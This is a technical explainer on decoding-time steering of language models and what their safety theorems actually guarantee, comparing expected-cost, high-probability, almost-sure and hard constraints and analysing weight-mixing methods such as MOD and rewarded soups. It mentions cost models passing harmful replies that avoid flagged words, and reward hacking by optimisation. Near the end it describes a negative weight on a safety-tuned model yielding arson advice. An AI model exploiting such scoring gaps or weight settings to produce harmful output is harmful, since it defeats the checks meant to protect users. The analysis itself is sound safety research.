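# Decoding-time control of language models and formal safety guarantees

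## What is decoding-time control, and what would a safety guarantee for it have to say?

Decoding-time control, also called inference-time alignment, is a family of methods for steering a language model's output during generation without changing the model's weights. The main alternatives are fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training, and prompting, which changes the input text. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), treats decoding as separate from both.

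The appeal of decoding-time control is mostly practical. Fine-tuning is expensive, and Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that developers may have to repeat it for each application, each group of users and each change in the safety requirements. Decoding methods avoid this because they work on a frozen model. Many of them try to balance helpfulness against harmlessness, and several come with theorems about safety. The value of such a theorem depends on easily missed details, such as whether it limits harm in each reply or only on average.

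### How a language model writes a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the part of the reply that already exists, $y_{<t}$, the model computes one number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

$$\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\frac{\exp(\text{logit of }y_t)}{\sum_{v}\exp(\text{logit of }v)}.$$

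The decoder, the procedure that turns these probabilities into text, picks a token, appends it and repeats until a stop token comes up. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Drawing one token at a time from these distributions is equivalent to drawing a complete reply from $\pi(y\mid x)$, as Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues explain in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024). We can therefore treat any decoder, however complicated, as a probability distribution over complete replies, and the safety theorems are about that distribution.

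Even ordinary decoding involves choices. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Temperature sampling divides the logits by a constant before sampling, which sharpens the distribution if the constant is below 1 and flattens it if it is above 1. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. A positive temperature leaves every token possible, while top-k and top-p give the discarded tokens zero probability.

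The reference model, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the unsteered language model whose output distribution a control method sets out to change.

### Scores for helpfulness and harm

To steer towards better replies, a decoder needs a way to score them. The scores usually come from two other learned models. A reward model $r(x,y)$ scores how helpful a reply is, and a cost model $c(x,y)$ scores how harmful it is. Much later work follows the pattern set by *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), in which crowdworkers ranked pairs of replies to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also labelled each reply as safe or unsafe, and a reply was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories.

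Dai and colleagues fit the reward model to the helpfulness rankings so that the probability of people preferring reply $y$ to reply $y'$ equals $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. They fit the cost model to the harmlessness rankings in the same way, with the more harmful reply getting the higher number. The rankings alone would leave the zero point arbitrary, so they add a term that pushes the costs of replies labelled unsafe above zero and the costs of replies labelled safe below it, so that a positive cost means "harmful".

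Separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness make sense because the two can rank replies differently. Dai and colleagues give the prompt "How to become a serial killer", for which a complete answer ranks above a refusal on helpfulness but below it on harmlessness. Both scores are still only estimates. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports cost models that flag safe replies for containing sensitive words and pass harmful replies that avoid them.

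For concreteness, take a single prompt to which the reference model can give just four replies.

| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0.05 | 2 | 1 |

In this example, A is a flat refusal, B is a safe and somewhat useful answer, and C and D are fuller but harmful answers. To keep the arithmetic simple, a safe reply has a cost of 0 and an unsafe reply has a cost of 1. The reference model gives an unsafe reply 20% of the time.

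### Where decoding can intervene

One way to control decoding is to change the token probabilities. Reward-augmented decoding, which Welleck and colleagues describe, takes the $k$ most probable next tokens, scores the partial reply that each would produce, adds a multiple of that score to the token's logit and samples from the resulting distribution. Partial replies are hard to judge, so *DeAL* (Huang, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024) has the model generate a few dozen more tokens from each candidate and scores the longer text, which makes decoding slower.

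A decoder can also choose among several complete replies. Best-of-N, the simplest such method, draws $N$ replies and returns the one with the highest score. It needs no access to logits, so it works with a model that an operator can reach only through a text interface.

Finally, a decoder can block tokens that would break a rule. At each step, a program removes these tokens and the decoder samples from the rest. Developers use this to make a model produce valid JSON, a common data format, or to keep it from using banned words. Sampling complete replies until one passes also enforces a rule strictly, but Welleck and colleagues warn that this may never end. Blocking suits rules that a program can check exactly, such as the presence of a keyword or a maximum length, but Huang and colleagues note that a decoder must rely on a learned estimate of harmlessness.

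In the four-reply example, adding a finite bonus or penalty to the scores raises some probabilities and lowers others, but all four stay above zero. Blocking reply D sets its probability to zero.

### The tilted distribution

How far should a decoder push towards high reward? The standard answer is an optimisation problem that charges a price for leaving the reference model behind:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \beta>0.$$

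Here $\mathcal D$ is a distribution of prompts. The KL divergence measures how far the steered distribution has moved from the reference distribution. For one prompt it is $\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, which is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The objective uses its average over prompts.

The penalty is used because the reward model is imperfect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual explanation. The reward model learned from replies that resemble the reference model's, so its scores are somewhat reliable for similar replies. Unrestricted maximisation can narrow the output to a few odd replies that score highly because of the reward model's errors.

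This problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, multiply the reference probability of every reply by the exponential of its scaled reward, then divide by the total:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y')}{\beta}\right).$$

This is the tilted distribution, a name that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also uses. The proof, which *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) sets out, takes only a few lines. Solve the formula above for the reward, which gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^{*}/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$, and substitute that into the objective for a single prompt. The terms in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel and leave

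$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and reaches zero only if $\pi=\pi^{*}$. So the tilted distribution is the unique best choice, and its value is $\beta\log Z(x)$.

The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it from the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution of statistical physics through control theory and reinforcement learning in the 2000s, before language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. Some works write $\exp(r/\beta)$, as here, so a large $\beta$ means little steering, while others write $\exp(\beta r)$, so a large $\beta$ means a lot. The scale, which is the number that multiplies the reward in the exponent, has the same meaning in both notations.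 At scale zero the tilted distribution is the reference model, and as the scale grows without limit it keeps only the highest-reward replies that the reference model could already produce, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes.

Applied to the four replies with scale 1, and with the reward alone, tilting gives the following.

| Reply | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Tilted probability |
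|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 × 1.00 = 0.500 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.30 × 2.72 = 0.815 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.15 × 7.39 = 1.108 | 0.397 |
| D | 0.05 × 7.39 = 0.369 | 0.132 |

The weights sum to $Z = 2.793$. Average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35. The unsafe share also rises, from 20% to about 53%, because the two harmful replies happen to be the most helpful and the calculation doesn't include cost. At scale 2, the unsafe share would be about 80%.

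The tilted distribution is optimal in that it best balances reward against distance from the reference model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the KL divergence of a tilted distribution from its reference is the expected scaled reward minus $\log Z$, which here is $1.35-1.03=0.32$. The objective, expected scaled reward minus KL divergence, is therefore 1.03 for the tilted distribution. It is 0.70 for the untouched reference model and 0.39 for a decoder that returns only C or D in their original ratio, which has a reward of 2 but a divergence of 1.61. Yet the tilted distribution is unsafe more often than not, so optimality for this objective implies nothing about safety unless the score includes safety.

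No real decoder can compute the tilt exactly, as in the table. Huang and colleagues put a typical vocabulary at around 30,000 tokens, which gives about $6\times10^{44}$ strings of just ten tokens, and the sum $Z$ has to include all of them. Generating one token at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because the exact probability of the next token under $\pi^{*}$ depends on the rewards of every possible way to continue the reply. Practical methods therefore approximate $\pi^{*}$, and a theorem about $\pi^{*}$ applies to a decoder only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

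### What a guarantee has to contain

No one can prove or refute that a decoder is safe without first specifying a property, such as that its replies contain no instructions for making weapons, are valid JSON, or have a cost of at most zero. Some of these properties can be defined much more precisely than others.

A guarantee also needs a way to decide whether a text meets the requirement. A program can check whether a text is valid JSON, but nearly all of the theorems about harm rely on a learned safety score, so they guarantee something only about that score. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which steers a model's internal states away from a region that a classifier has learned to treat as unsafe, states this limitation more openly than most. It disclaims any worst-case guarantee because that would require a classifier that matches real text-level safety for all possible prompts and generations.

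Theorems also differ in which prompts they cover. Some cover a fixed list, some cover prompts drawn at random from a distribution $\mathcal D$, and a few cover any prompt. The difference between the last two is large in practice, since people who try to break a model deliberately write prompts unlike the ones its developers had in mind.

A guarantee's assumptions matter as much as its conclusion. Chittepu and colleagues, for example, assume that both scores are fixed and bounded and that some allowed distribution has an expected cost strictly below the limit. They claim that their result can be interpreted exactly in terms of expected cost only for methods that sample complete replies, and they call using the same score to steer token by token a heuristic. A reader who missed that restriction would think the theorem covers decoders that it doesn't.

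What remains is the strength of the claim, where the same English word, "safe", hides the largest differences.

### Four strengths of claim

The weakest common form is an expected-cost constraint, a limit $\tau$ on harm averaged over prompts and replies:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[c(x,y)\right]\le\tau.$$

Constraining the expected cost is popular largely because it is convenient. As Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) explain in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so an optimiser can combine the two in one weighted sum. Dai and colleagues started with a stricter constraint, that the cost be at most zero for every reply to every prompt. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the expected cost instead, and that substitution has since spread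 through the field.

When a safety constraint limits only the average cost, very safe replies can offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model answers two prompts, at costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, which is under the limit of zero, but the second answer is harmful. They also observed the problem in a fine-tuning experiment that started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Further training under the expected-cost constraint made the model no safer, since the constraint already held. Training that penalised only the positive part of each cost, so that very safe replies could not offset unsafe ones, reduced the number of unsafe replies.

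Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove that a nonnegative harm with a mean of at most $\mu$ can still exceed a threshold $\tau>\mu$ with probability at least $\alpha$, for any $\alpha$ with $\alpha\tau<\mu$. They correctly conclude that controlling the mean does not ensure reliability. But the condition $\alpha\tau<\mu$ also reflects an upper limit, because by Markov's inequality such a harm exceeds $\tau$ with probability at most $\mu/\tau$. Limiting the expected value of a nonnegative cost therefore also limits how often failures occur, though loosely. This bound does not hold when costs can go far below zero, like those of Dai and colleagues, because a sufficiently negative cost can offset any number of failures.

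A high-probability bound limits the frequency directly. Over the random choice of prompts and replies, it has the form

$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[c(x,y)\le\tau\right]\ge 1-\alpha.$$

But "with high probability" often refers to something else, namely the luck of the data that went into setting up the method. If a developer uses a random calibration set $S$, a collection of sample prompts and replies, to choose a threshold or a weight, the resulting decoder $\pi_S$ is itself random, and the theorem may read

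$$\mathbb{P}_{S}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_S(\cdot\mid x)}[c(x,y)]\le\tau\,\right]\ge 1-\delta.$$

A constraint on expected cost can also carry a confidence level. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$ over the randomness of learning, expected cost stays within a limit. The theorem does not guarantee that each individual run will stay within it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies high-confidence limits on cost to the fine-tuning of language models. If a harmful reply has a cost of 1 and any other reply a cost of 0, a developer can be 99% confident that expected cost is at most 0.05 and still release a decoder that gives a harmful reply one time in twenty.

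Even with a tiny $\alpha$, an unsafe reply can become likely over many attempts. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) considers models that give an unsafe reply to a certain prompt about once in a million attempts. Ten trial replies would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including an unsafe one. If the attempts are independent, a million of them have about a 63% chance of including at least one.

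An almost-sure constraint removes the allowance:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[c(x,y)\le\tau\right]=1.$$

The notion comes from reinforcement learning, where *Saute RL* (2022) defines decision problems with a constraint of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a toy problem to show how such a constraint differs from a limit on the average. An agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the damage. Under an almost-sure limit of 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right, so the damage is always 5. Under an expected limit of $c$, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ at each step. With $c=5$, the average damage is also 5, but about a third of the runs exceed 5 and about one in forty reaches 20.

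Exponentials of finite numbers are positive, so a tilt with finite scores never reduces a reply's probability to zero, however heavily it penalises cost. A tilted distribution can therefore satisfy an almost-sure limit only if the reference model already does. Otherwise, satisfying the limit requires removing the replies that violate it.

The strongest form is a hard constraint, a property $\varphi$ that every output the decoder can produce has by construction:

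$$\varphi(x,y)\text{ holds for every prompt }x\text{ and every }y\text{ with }\pi(y\mid x)>0.$$

For one fixed prompt, a hard constraint is the same as an almost-sure constraint on the same property, because replies are finite strings of tokens and a set of them has total probability zero exactly when each member does. Across prompts the two can differ, because an almost-sure constraint ignores any prompt to which $\mathcal D$ gives zero probability, while a hard constraint applies to those prompts too. For the same property and limit, a hard constraint implies the almost-sure one, which in turn implies both the expected-cost limit and the high-probability bound over replies for any $\alpha$. None of the converses holds in general.

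Suppose a decoder answers the example prompt with A 60% of the time, B 35% and D 5%, and never with C. Its replies are unsafe 5% of the time, a large improvement on the reference model's 20%.

| Claim | Condition | This decoder | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | average cost at most 0.10 | 0.05 | yes |
| High probability over replies, α = 0.10 | cost 0 with probability at least 0.90 | 0.95 | yes |
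| High probability over replies, α = 0.01 | cost 0 with probability at least 0.99 | 0.95 | no |
| Almost sure | cost 0 with probability 1 | 0.95 | no |
| Every output | cost 0 for each possible reply | D has cost 1 | no |

An operator who served this prompt a million times would send out around 50,000 harmful replies without ever breaching the expected-cost limit.

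## What do methods that mix models by weights establish?

In the four-reply example, steering towards helpfulness alone made the harmful replies more likely. The usual remedy is to score harmlessness as well and give each objective a weight. A cautious operator can then put 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness, and another operator can do the reverse. Let $R_1,\dots,R_M$ be the scores for $M$ objectives, with higher numbers better for all of them, so that a harmlessness score is a negative multiple of the cost. Let $w_1,\dots,w_M$ be non-negative weights that sum to 1. The target is

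$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i R_i(x,y)\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is the earlier objective with a weighted sum in place of the reward, so its solution is again a tilted distribution. The practical difficulty is supporting many weightings without optimizing separately for each one.

### Training for several objectives

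The direct approach is to fit one reward model per objective, fix the weights and use reinforcement learning to train a language model on the weighted sum of the rewards. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes this standard procedure. Each new set of weights requires another training run and another model to store.

An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome improves one objective without making another worse, and the Pareto front is the set of all such outcomes. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) recall in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that any outcome that maximises a weighted sum with only positive weights is Pareto-optimal, because an outcome that was at least as good on every objective and better on one would have a higher sum. If a weight is zero, the maximiser may not be Pareto-optimal, because it may be possible to improve that objective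 without making any other worse.

None of this limits how harmful a reply can be. Among the four replies, C, a harmful answer, is Pareto-optimal, because A and B are safer but less helpful, and D has the same scores as C. The flat refusal A is not Pareto-optimal, because B is just as safe and more helpful.

He, Yang and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *One Model for All*, that weighted sums often miss the non-convex parts of a Pareto front. This matters less for average scores than it might seem. Choosing at random between two distributions can achieve any average between theirs, so the averages that unrestricted distributions can reach form a convex set. Gaps can still arise if the decoder must return a single fixed reply, or if training can reach only some distributions.

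Zhou and colleagues' own method, MODPO, aims at the same target without reinforcement learning. It extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of replies that people have compared. Take two objectives. People's comparisons reflect $R_1$, which has weight $w>0$, and an existing reward model supplies $R_2$. Solving the tilted distribution for the weighted score gives $wR_1+(1-w)R_2=\beta\log(\pi^{*}/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. For a preferred reply $y^{+}$ and a rejected reply $y^{-}$ to the same prompt, subtraction removes the intractable $Z$:

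$$R_1(y^{+})-R_1(y^{-})=\frac{1}{w}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y^{+})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y^{-})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-})}-(1-w)\big(R_2(y^{+})-R_2(y^{-})\big)\right].$$

MODPO replaces $\pi^{*}$ with a trainable model and minimises $-\log\sigma$ of the right-hand side over the comparisons. The last term is a margin, so if people preferred a reply that does badly on the second objective, the model needs to raise that reply's probability by less. Zhou and colleagues prove that the loss has the same optimum as reinforcement learning on the weighted reward, and they report equal or better trade-offs with about a third of the computation. MODPO still needs one trained model per weighting.

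*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) needs only one training run per objective. It fine-tunes copies of one pretrained model, each on a different reward, and then averages the copies' parameters in whatever proportions the user wants. Neural networks are nonlinear, so there is no obvious reason this should work, and the paper relies on two working hypotheses. The first is that the averaged model scores at least as well on every reward as the average of the separate models' scores. The second is that the averaged models together cover the Pareto front, in which case, for any weighted sum of the rewards, some average is optimal.

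They prove both hypotheses only approximately, and only for quadratic rewards whose curvature matrices are diagonal in the same coordinates. They defend this simplification for copies that stay close together during fine-tuning. Their experiments with LLaMA-7b support the method reasonably well. They measured the area that each set of models left uncovered, where lower is better. On news summaries, parameter averaging scored 0.367 and separate training on each weighting scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, averaging scored 1.176 and separate training 1.186.

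A model can also learn to take the weights as part of its prompt, so only one training run is needed. MOC, a method from He and colleagues, does this with reinforcement learning on Llama models. They start by requiring the model's average scores to stay within a set distance of the weight vector, then replace this constraint with a penalty, which they acknowledge is a relaxation. When they traded harmlessness against helpfulness, MOC's outputs covered an area of 10.2 in the space of scores (higher is better), compared with 9.0 for reinforcement learning on the weighted reward and 8.9 for rewarded soups. The comparison somewhat favours MOC because it used eleven weightings and the weighted-reward baseline used five, and extra points can only enlarge the area.

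Lee and colleagues found that training on a fixed mix of weights leaves some trade-offs badly learned, and which ones depends on the objectives. Their method, MAESTRO, trains one model against an adversary that shifts the sampled weights towards those on which the model currently performs worst. In October 2026 they reported that MAESTRO achieved the best Pareto front on most of their tasks with 8.95 GPU-hours of training, about a tenth of what it takes to train a separate model for each weighting.

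The worst case in MAESTRO is over the weights a user might request. The scores are still averages over prompts and replies, so this robustness does not protect against a hostile prompt. One of Lee and colleagues' examples puts "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" in front of a question about making a bomb. The 80% is a coefficient in a sum and does not measure how often the answer will be safe.

### The product rule

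Multi-objective decoding (MOD), presented in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024), applies the weights during text generation. Like rewarded soups, it starts from one tuned model per objective, but it combines the models' predictions rather than their parameters.

The rule follows from the tilted distribution. Suppose each tuned model $\pi_i$ is the exact optimum for its own score, with the same reference model and the same $\beta$ for all of them. Then $\pi_i=\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(R_i/\beta)/Z_i$, so $\exp(R_i/\beta)$ is proportional to $\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Substituting this into the optimum for the weighted sum gives

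$$\pi_w\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\prod_{i}\exp\!\left(\frac{R_i}{\beta}\right)^{w_i}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\prod_{i}\left(\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{w_i}=\;\prod_{i}\pi_i^{\,w_i}.$$

The reference model cancels in the last step because the weights sum to 1. The reward models no longer appear either, so an operator needs only the tuned models and the weights.

At each step, MOD runs every model on the prompt and the text so far, takes the weighted sum of their log-probabilities for each possible next token, and picks the token with the highest sum. The models must therefore share a vocabulary.

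The running example uses $\beta=1$, one model tuned for 2 × reward, and another tuned for −4 × cost. Equal weights give a combined score of reward minus 2 × cost. In the last two columns, the first weight applies to the helpfulness model.

| Reply | Tuned for 2 × reward | Tuned for −4 × cost | Mixture, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Mixture, weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.037 | 0.622 | 0.330 | 0.119 |
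| B | 0.163 | 0.373 | 0.538 | 0.355 |
| C | 0.601 | 0.003 | 0.099 | 0.395 |
| D | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.132 |
| Unsafe share | 80% | 0.5% | 13% | 53% |

With equal weights, the most probable complete reply is B, which is safe and useful. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the larger on helpfulness, it is C, which is harmful. The most probable reply changes from B to C when the weight on helpfulness passes about 0.78.

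The product rule is exact for complete replies, but MOD applies it one token at a time. Renormalising at every step ignores how much the models will disagree later in the reply, which can raise or lower the probability of a harmful reply. Suppose A opens with one word while B, C and D all open with another. Sampling from the equal mixture token by token then gives a harmful reply about 16% of the time, compared with 13% for the exact product. If instead A and B share one opening word and C and D share another, the figure is about 12%. Correcting the error would require estimating how each partial reply is likely to continue, which value functions are meant to do.

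### What the four theorems prove

Theorem 1 is MOD's optimality result. For any prompt and weights, there is some threshold $T$ for which the reply with the highest product $\prod_i\pi_i^{w_i}$ solves

$$\max_{y}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i w_iR_i(x,y)\ge T.$$

In the proof, $T$ is the weighted score of the reply that the rule has already picked, so a user cannot set it as a constraint. The theorem therefore means that no other reply is both more probable under the reference model and at least as good on the weighted score. Such a reply would have a higher product, and the rule would have picked it.

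In the running example, equal weights give output B and a threshold $T$ of 1, while weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give output C and a $T$ of 2.4. C is the more probable of the two replies that meet the second threshold, so the theorem holds in full even though C is harmful. He and colleagues credit MOD with "formal guarantees on objective trade-offs", which is fair only if a guarantee about the weighted sum counts as one, because MOD sets no separate limit on any objective.

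The theorem also assumes perfectly tuned models and a search over all complete replies. Shi and colleagues replace the search with greedy token choice, which they expect to reduce performance only slightly, but no theorem covers that step.

In Theorem 3, Shi and colleagues consider penalties for departing from the reference model of the form $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})]$, with $f$ convex. The KL divergence is the case $f(u)=u\log u$. They call $f$ a barrier function if it has no finite slope at zero, which is true of $u\log u$ but not of the functions behind total variation and the chi-squared divergence. Under a barrier penalty, an optimal model never reduces a reply's probability to zero, because close to zero, any further reduction would raise the penalty by more than it could raise the expected reward.

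Without a barrier, any method that uses only the models and the weights can fall arbitrarily far short of another distribution for some rewards, even when the models are perfectly tuned. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has four replies, two objectives and no penalty.

- Reply 1 scores 1 on the first objective and −1 on the second.
- Reply 2 scores −1 on the first objective and 1 on the second.
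- Either reply 3 or reply 4 scores 0.5 on both objectives, and the other scores 0 on both.

The first tuned model always gives reply 1 and the second always gives reply 2. At equal weights, the best reply is either 3 or 4, whichever scores 0.5. The tuned models are the same whether that is 3 or 4, so no way of combining them can identify the best reply.

The optimality proof requires the tuned models to give positive probability to every reply that the reference model can give, including harmful ones. If the reference model can give any harmful reply, this requirement means the mixture can give it too, so the mixture can't meet a safety constraint that must hold with probability 1.

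Theorem 2 shows that no average of the tuned models' parameters may give the optimum for a weighted sum of objectives. For the KL divergence, the proof builds a tiny two-layer network with three possible replies, each of which scores 1 on its own objective and 0 on the other two. Averaging the parameters in proportions $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\lambda_3$ gives the logits $\lambda_1^2,\lambda_2^2,\lambda_3^2$, because each proportion enters once in each layer. For objective weights 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the optimum requires logits of the form $t$, $t+1/3$ and $t+2/3$. The proportions would then have to be the square roots of these numbers, which add up to at least 1.39, but proportions must add up to 1.

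The theorem is an existence result, so it rules out any general guarantee for rewarded soups but doesn't imply that they do badly on real models. Shi and colleagues add an experiment on two T5-large models, one tuned for relevance and the other for factuality. In the last two layers of one model, they flipped the signs of two sets of attention parameters. This left the model's output unchanged, because the signs cancel when the two sets are multiplied, but it made parameter averaging noticeably worse. Such a change cannot affect MOD, which uses only the models' outputs.

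Theorem 4 drops the assumption that the tuned models are perfect. Let $p_i$ be the exact optimum for objective $i$ and $\pi_i$ the model that training actually produced. Suppose that $|\log p_i(y\mid x)-\log\pi_i(y\mid x)|\le L$ for every prompt and reply, and that the KL divergences $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_i)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_i)$ are at most $C$, which here is a number and not a reply. The mixture then falls short of the best possible objective value by at most

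$$V^{*}-V\;\le\;2\exp(C)\cdot L.$$

The shortfall is in units of reward divided by $\beta$, and it equals the KL divergence of the mixture from the true optimum.

The factor $\exp(C)$ is unnecessary. If each log-probability is off by at most $L$, then their weighted sum and the logarithm of the normalising total are each off by at most $L$. The mixture's log-probabilities are therefore off by at most $2L$, so the KL divergence is at most $2L$.

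Even the tighter bound is demanding, because $L$ has to cover the worst complete reply. An error of 0.01 per token can add up to 2 over 200 tokens. In the running example, $C$ must be at least 1.21, so with $L=0.1$ the theorem allows a shortfall of 0.67 and the tighter bound allows 0.2. The unsteered reference model is only 0.12 below the equal-weight optimum, so neither bound rules out a mixture that is worse than the reference model.

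Nor does a shortfall of zero rule out harm: the equal mixture in the table has none, and 13% of its replies are harmful.

### The experiments of 2024

MOD's headline result is a 12.8% gain over parameter averaging. Shi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B models tuned separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour on 2,000 prompts from a dialogue dataset made by the AI company Anthropic, and scored the outputs with reward models. At equal weights, MOD's weighted score was 0.44 and that of rewarded soups was 0.39. A percentage is an odd way to express this difference because the zero point of a learned reward is usually arbitrary, and adding a constant to every score would change the percentage.

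With equal weights, MOD scored higher than rewarded soups on harmlessness (0.50 against 0.22) and humour (0.67 against 0.46) but lower on helpfulness (0.15 against 0.49). Its harmlessness score was less than a third of the 1.62 scored by the model tuned only for harmlessness. MOD won in seven of ten mixed weightings, and rewarded soups won in the other three, which all gave helpfulness a weight of at least 0.4.

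MOD came close to methods that retrain for each weighting but did not always match them. It did worse than reinforcement learning on the weighted reward when balancing harmlessness against humour, and slightly worse than MODPO on a safety task with a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model.

Shi and colleagues also tested imperfect models by stopping the training of three Mistral-7B models early. With the KL penalty, MOD averaged 59.5 across five quality ratings, compared with 59.0 for the best single model and 57.8 for parameter averaging. With another barrier penalty, MOD averaged 56.0, below the best single model's 57.2.

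The experiment with larger models combined three openly released models from the Tülu 2 family. One has 7 billion parameters and was trained for coding. The other two have 13 billion parameters, one tuned for safety (HH) and one for general quality (Ultra). The table lists the weights in the order coding, safety, quality. Lower scores are better for toxicity, measured on the Toxigen benchmark, and higher scores are better for the rest.

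| Model or weights | Toxicity | Coding | Mathematics (GSM) | Reasoning (BBH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTülu-2-7B | 5 | 41.7 | 33 | 49.1 |
| Tülu-2-HH-13B | 0 | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 |
| Tülu-2-Ultra-13B | 1.1 | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.01 | 22.0 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 0.63 | 35.4 | 49 | 55.0 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.58 | 45.1 | 44 | 53.0 |

The claim that MOD cut toxicity to nearly zero and improved the other measures by 7.9% to 33.3% is based on the last row. Those comparisons are with the coding model, which was by far the most toxic of the three. The safety model alone had already scored zero for toxicity. The last mixture does beat all three models on both coding and reasoning, which is a good result for a method that needs no further training. But at roughly equal weights, the mixture scored lower on coding than any of the three models did alone.

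The theorems don't explain these results because they assume that all the tuned models were tuned optimally from one shared reference model. The Tülu models differ in size, and the coding model came from ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues extend the method to such models by assuming that supervised fine-tuning implicitly optimises some reward.

This work has two acknowledged limits. The analysis is tabular, so it treats each reply's probability as a number that can be set freely and ignores the errors of a real network. Decoding token by token from a distribution defined over complete replies may also lower performance.

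Whoever controls the weights can also use a safety-tuned model to make the output more harmful. Shi and colleagues gave the harmlessness model a negative weight and raised the other weight to keep the sum at 1. On the safety task, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9 when the harmlessness model's weight went from 0 to −4 and the other weight from 1 to 5, and the mixture gave enthusiastic advice on arson.

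### Why a weight is not a limit

Tilting with finite scores never reduces a probability to zero, so sampling from a mixture can produce any reply that all of its component models can produce. A component model can rule out a reply only by giving it exactly zero probability, and it then does so at any positive weight. Greedy decoding gives zero probability to every reply except the one that scores highest in the weighted comparison, which was C at weights 0.8 and 0.2.

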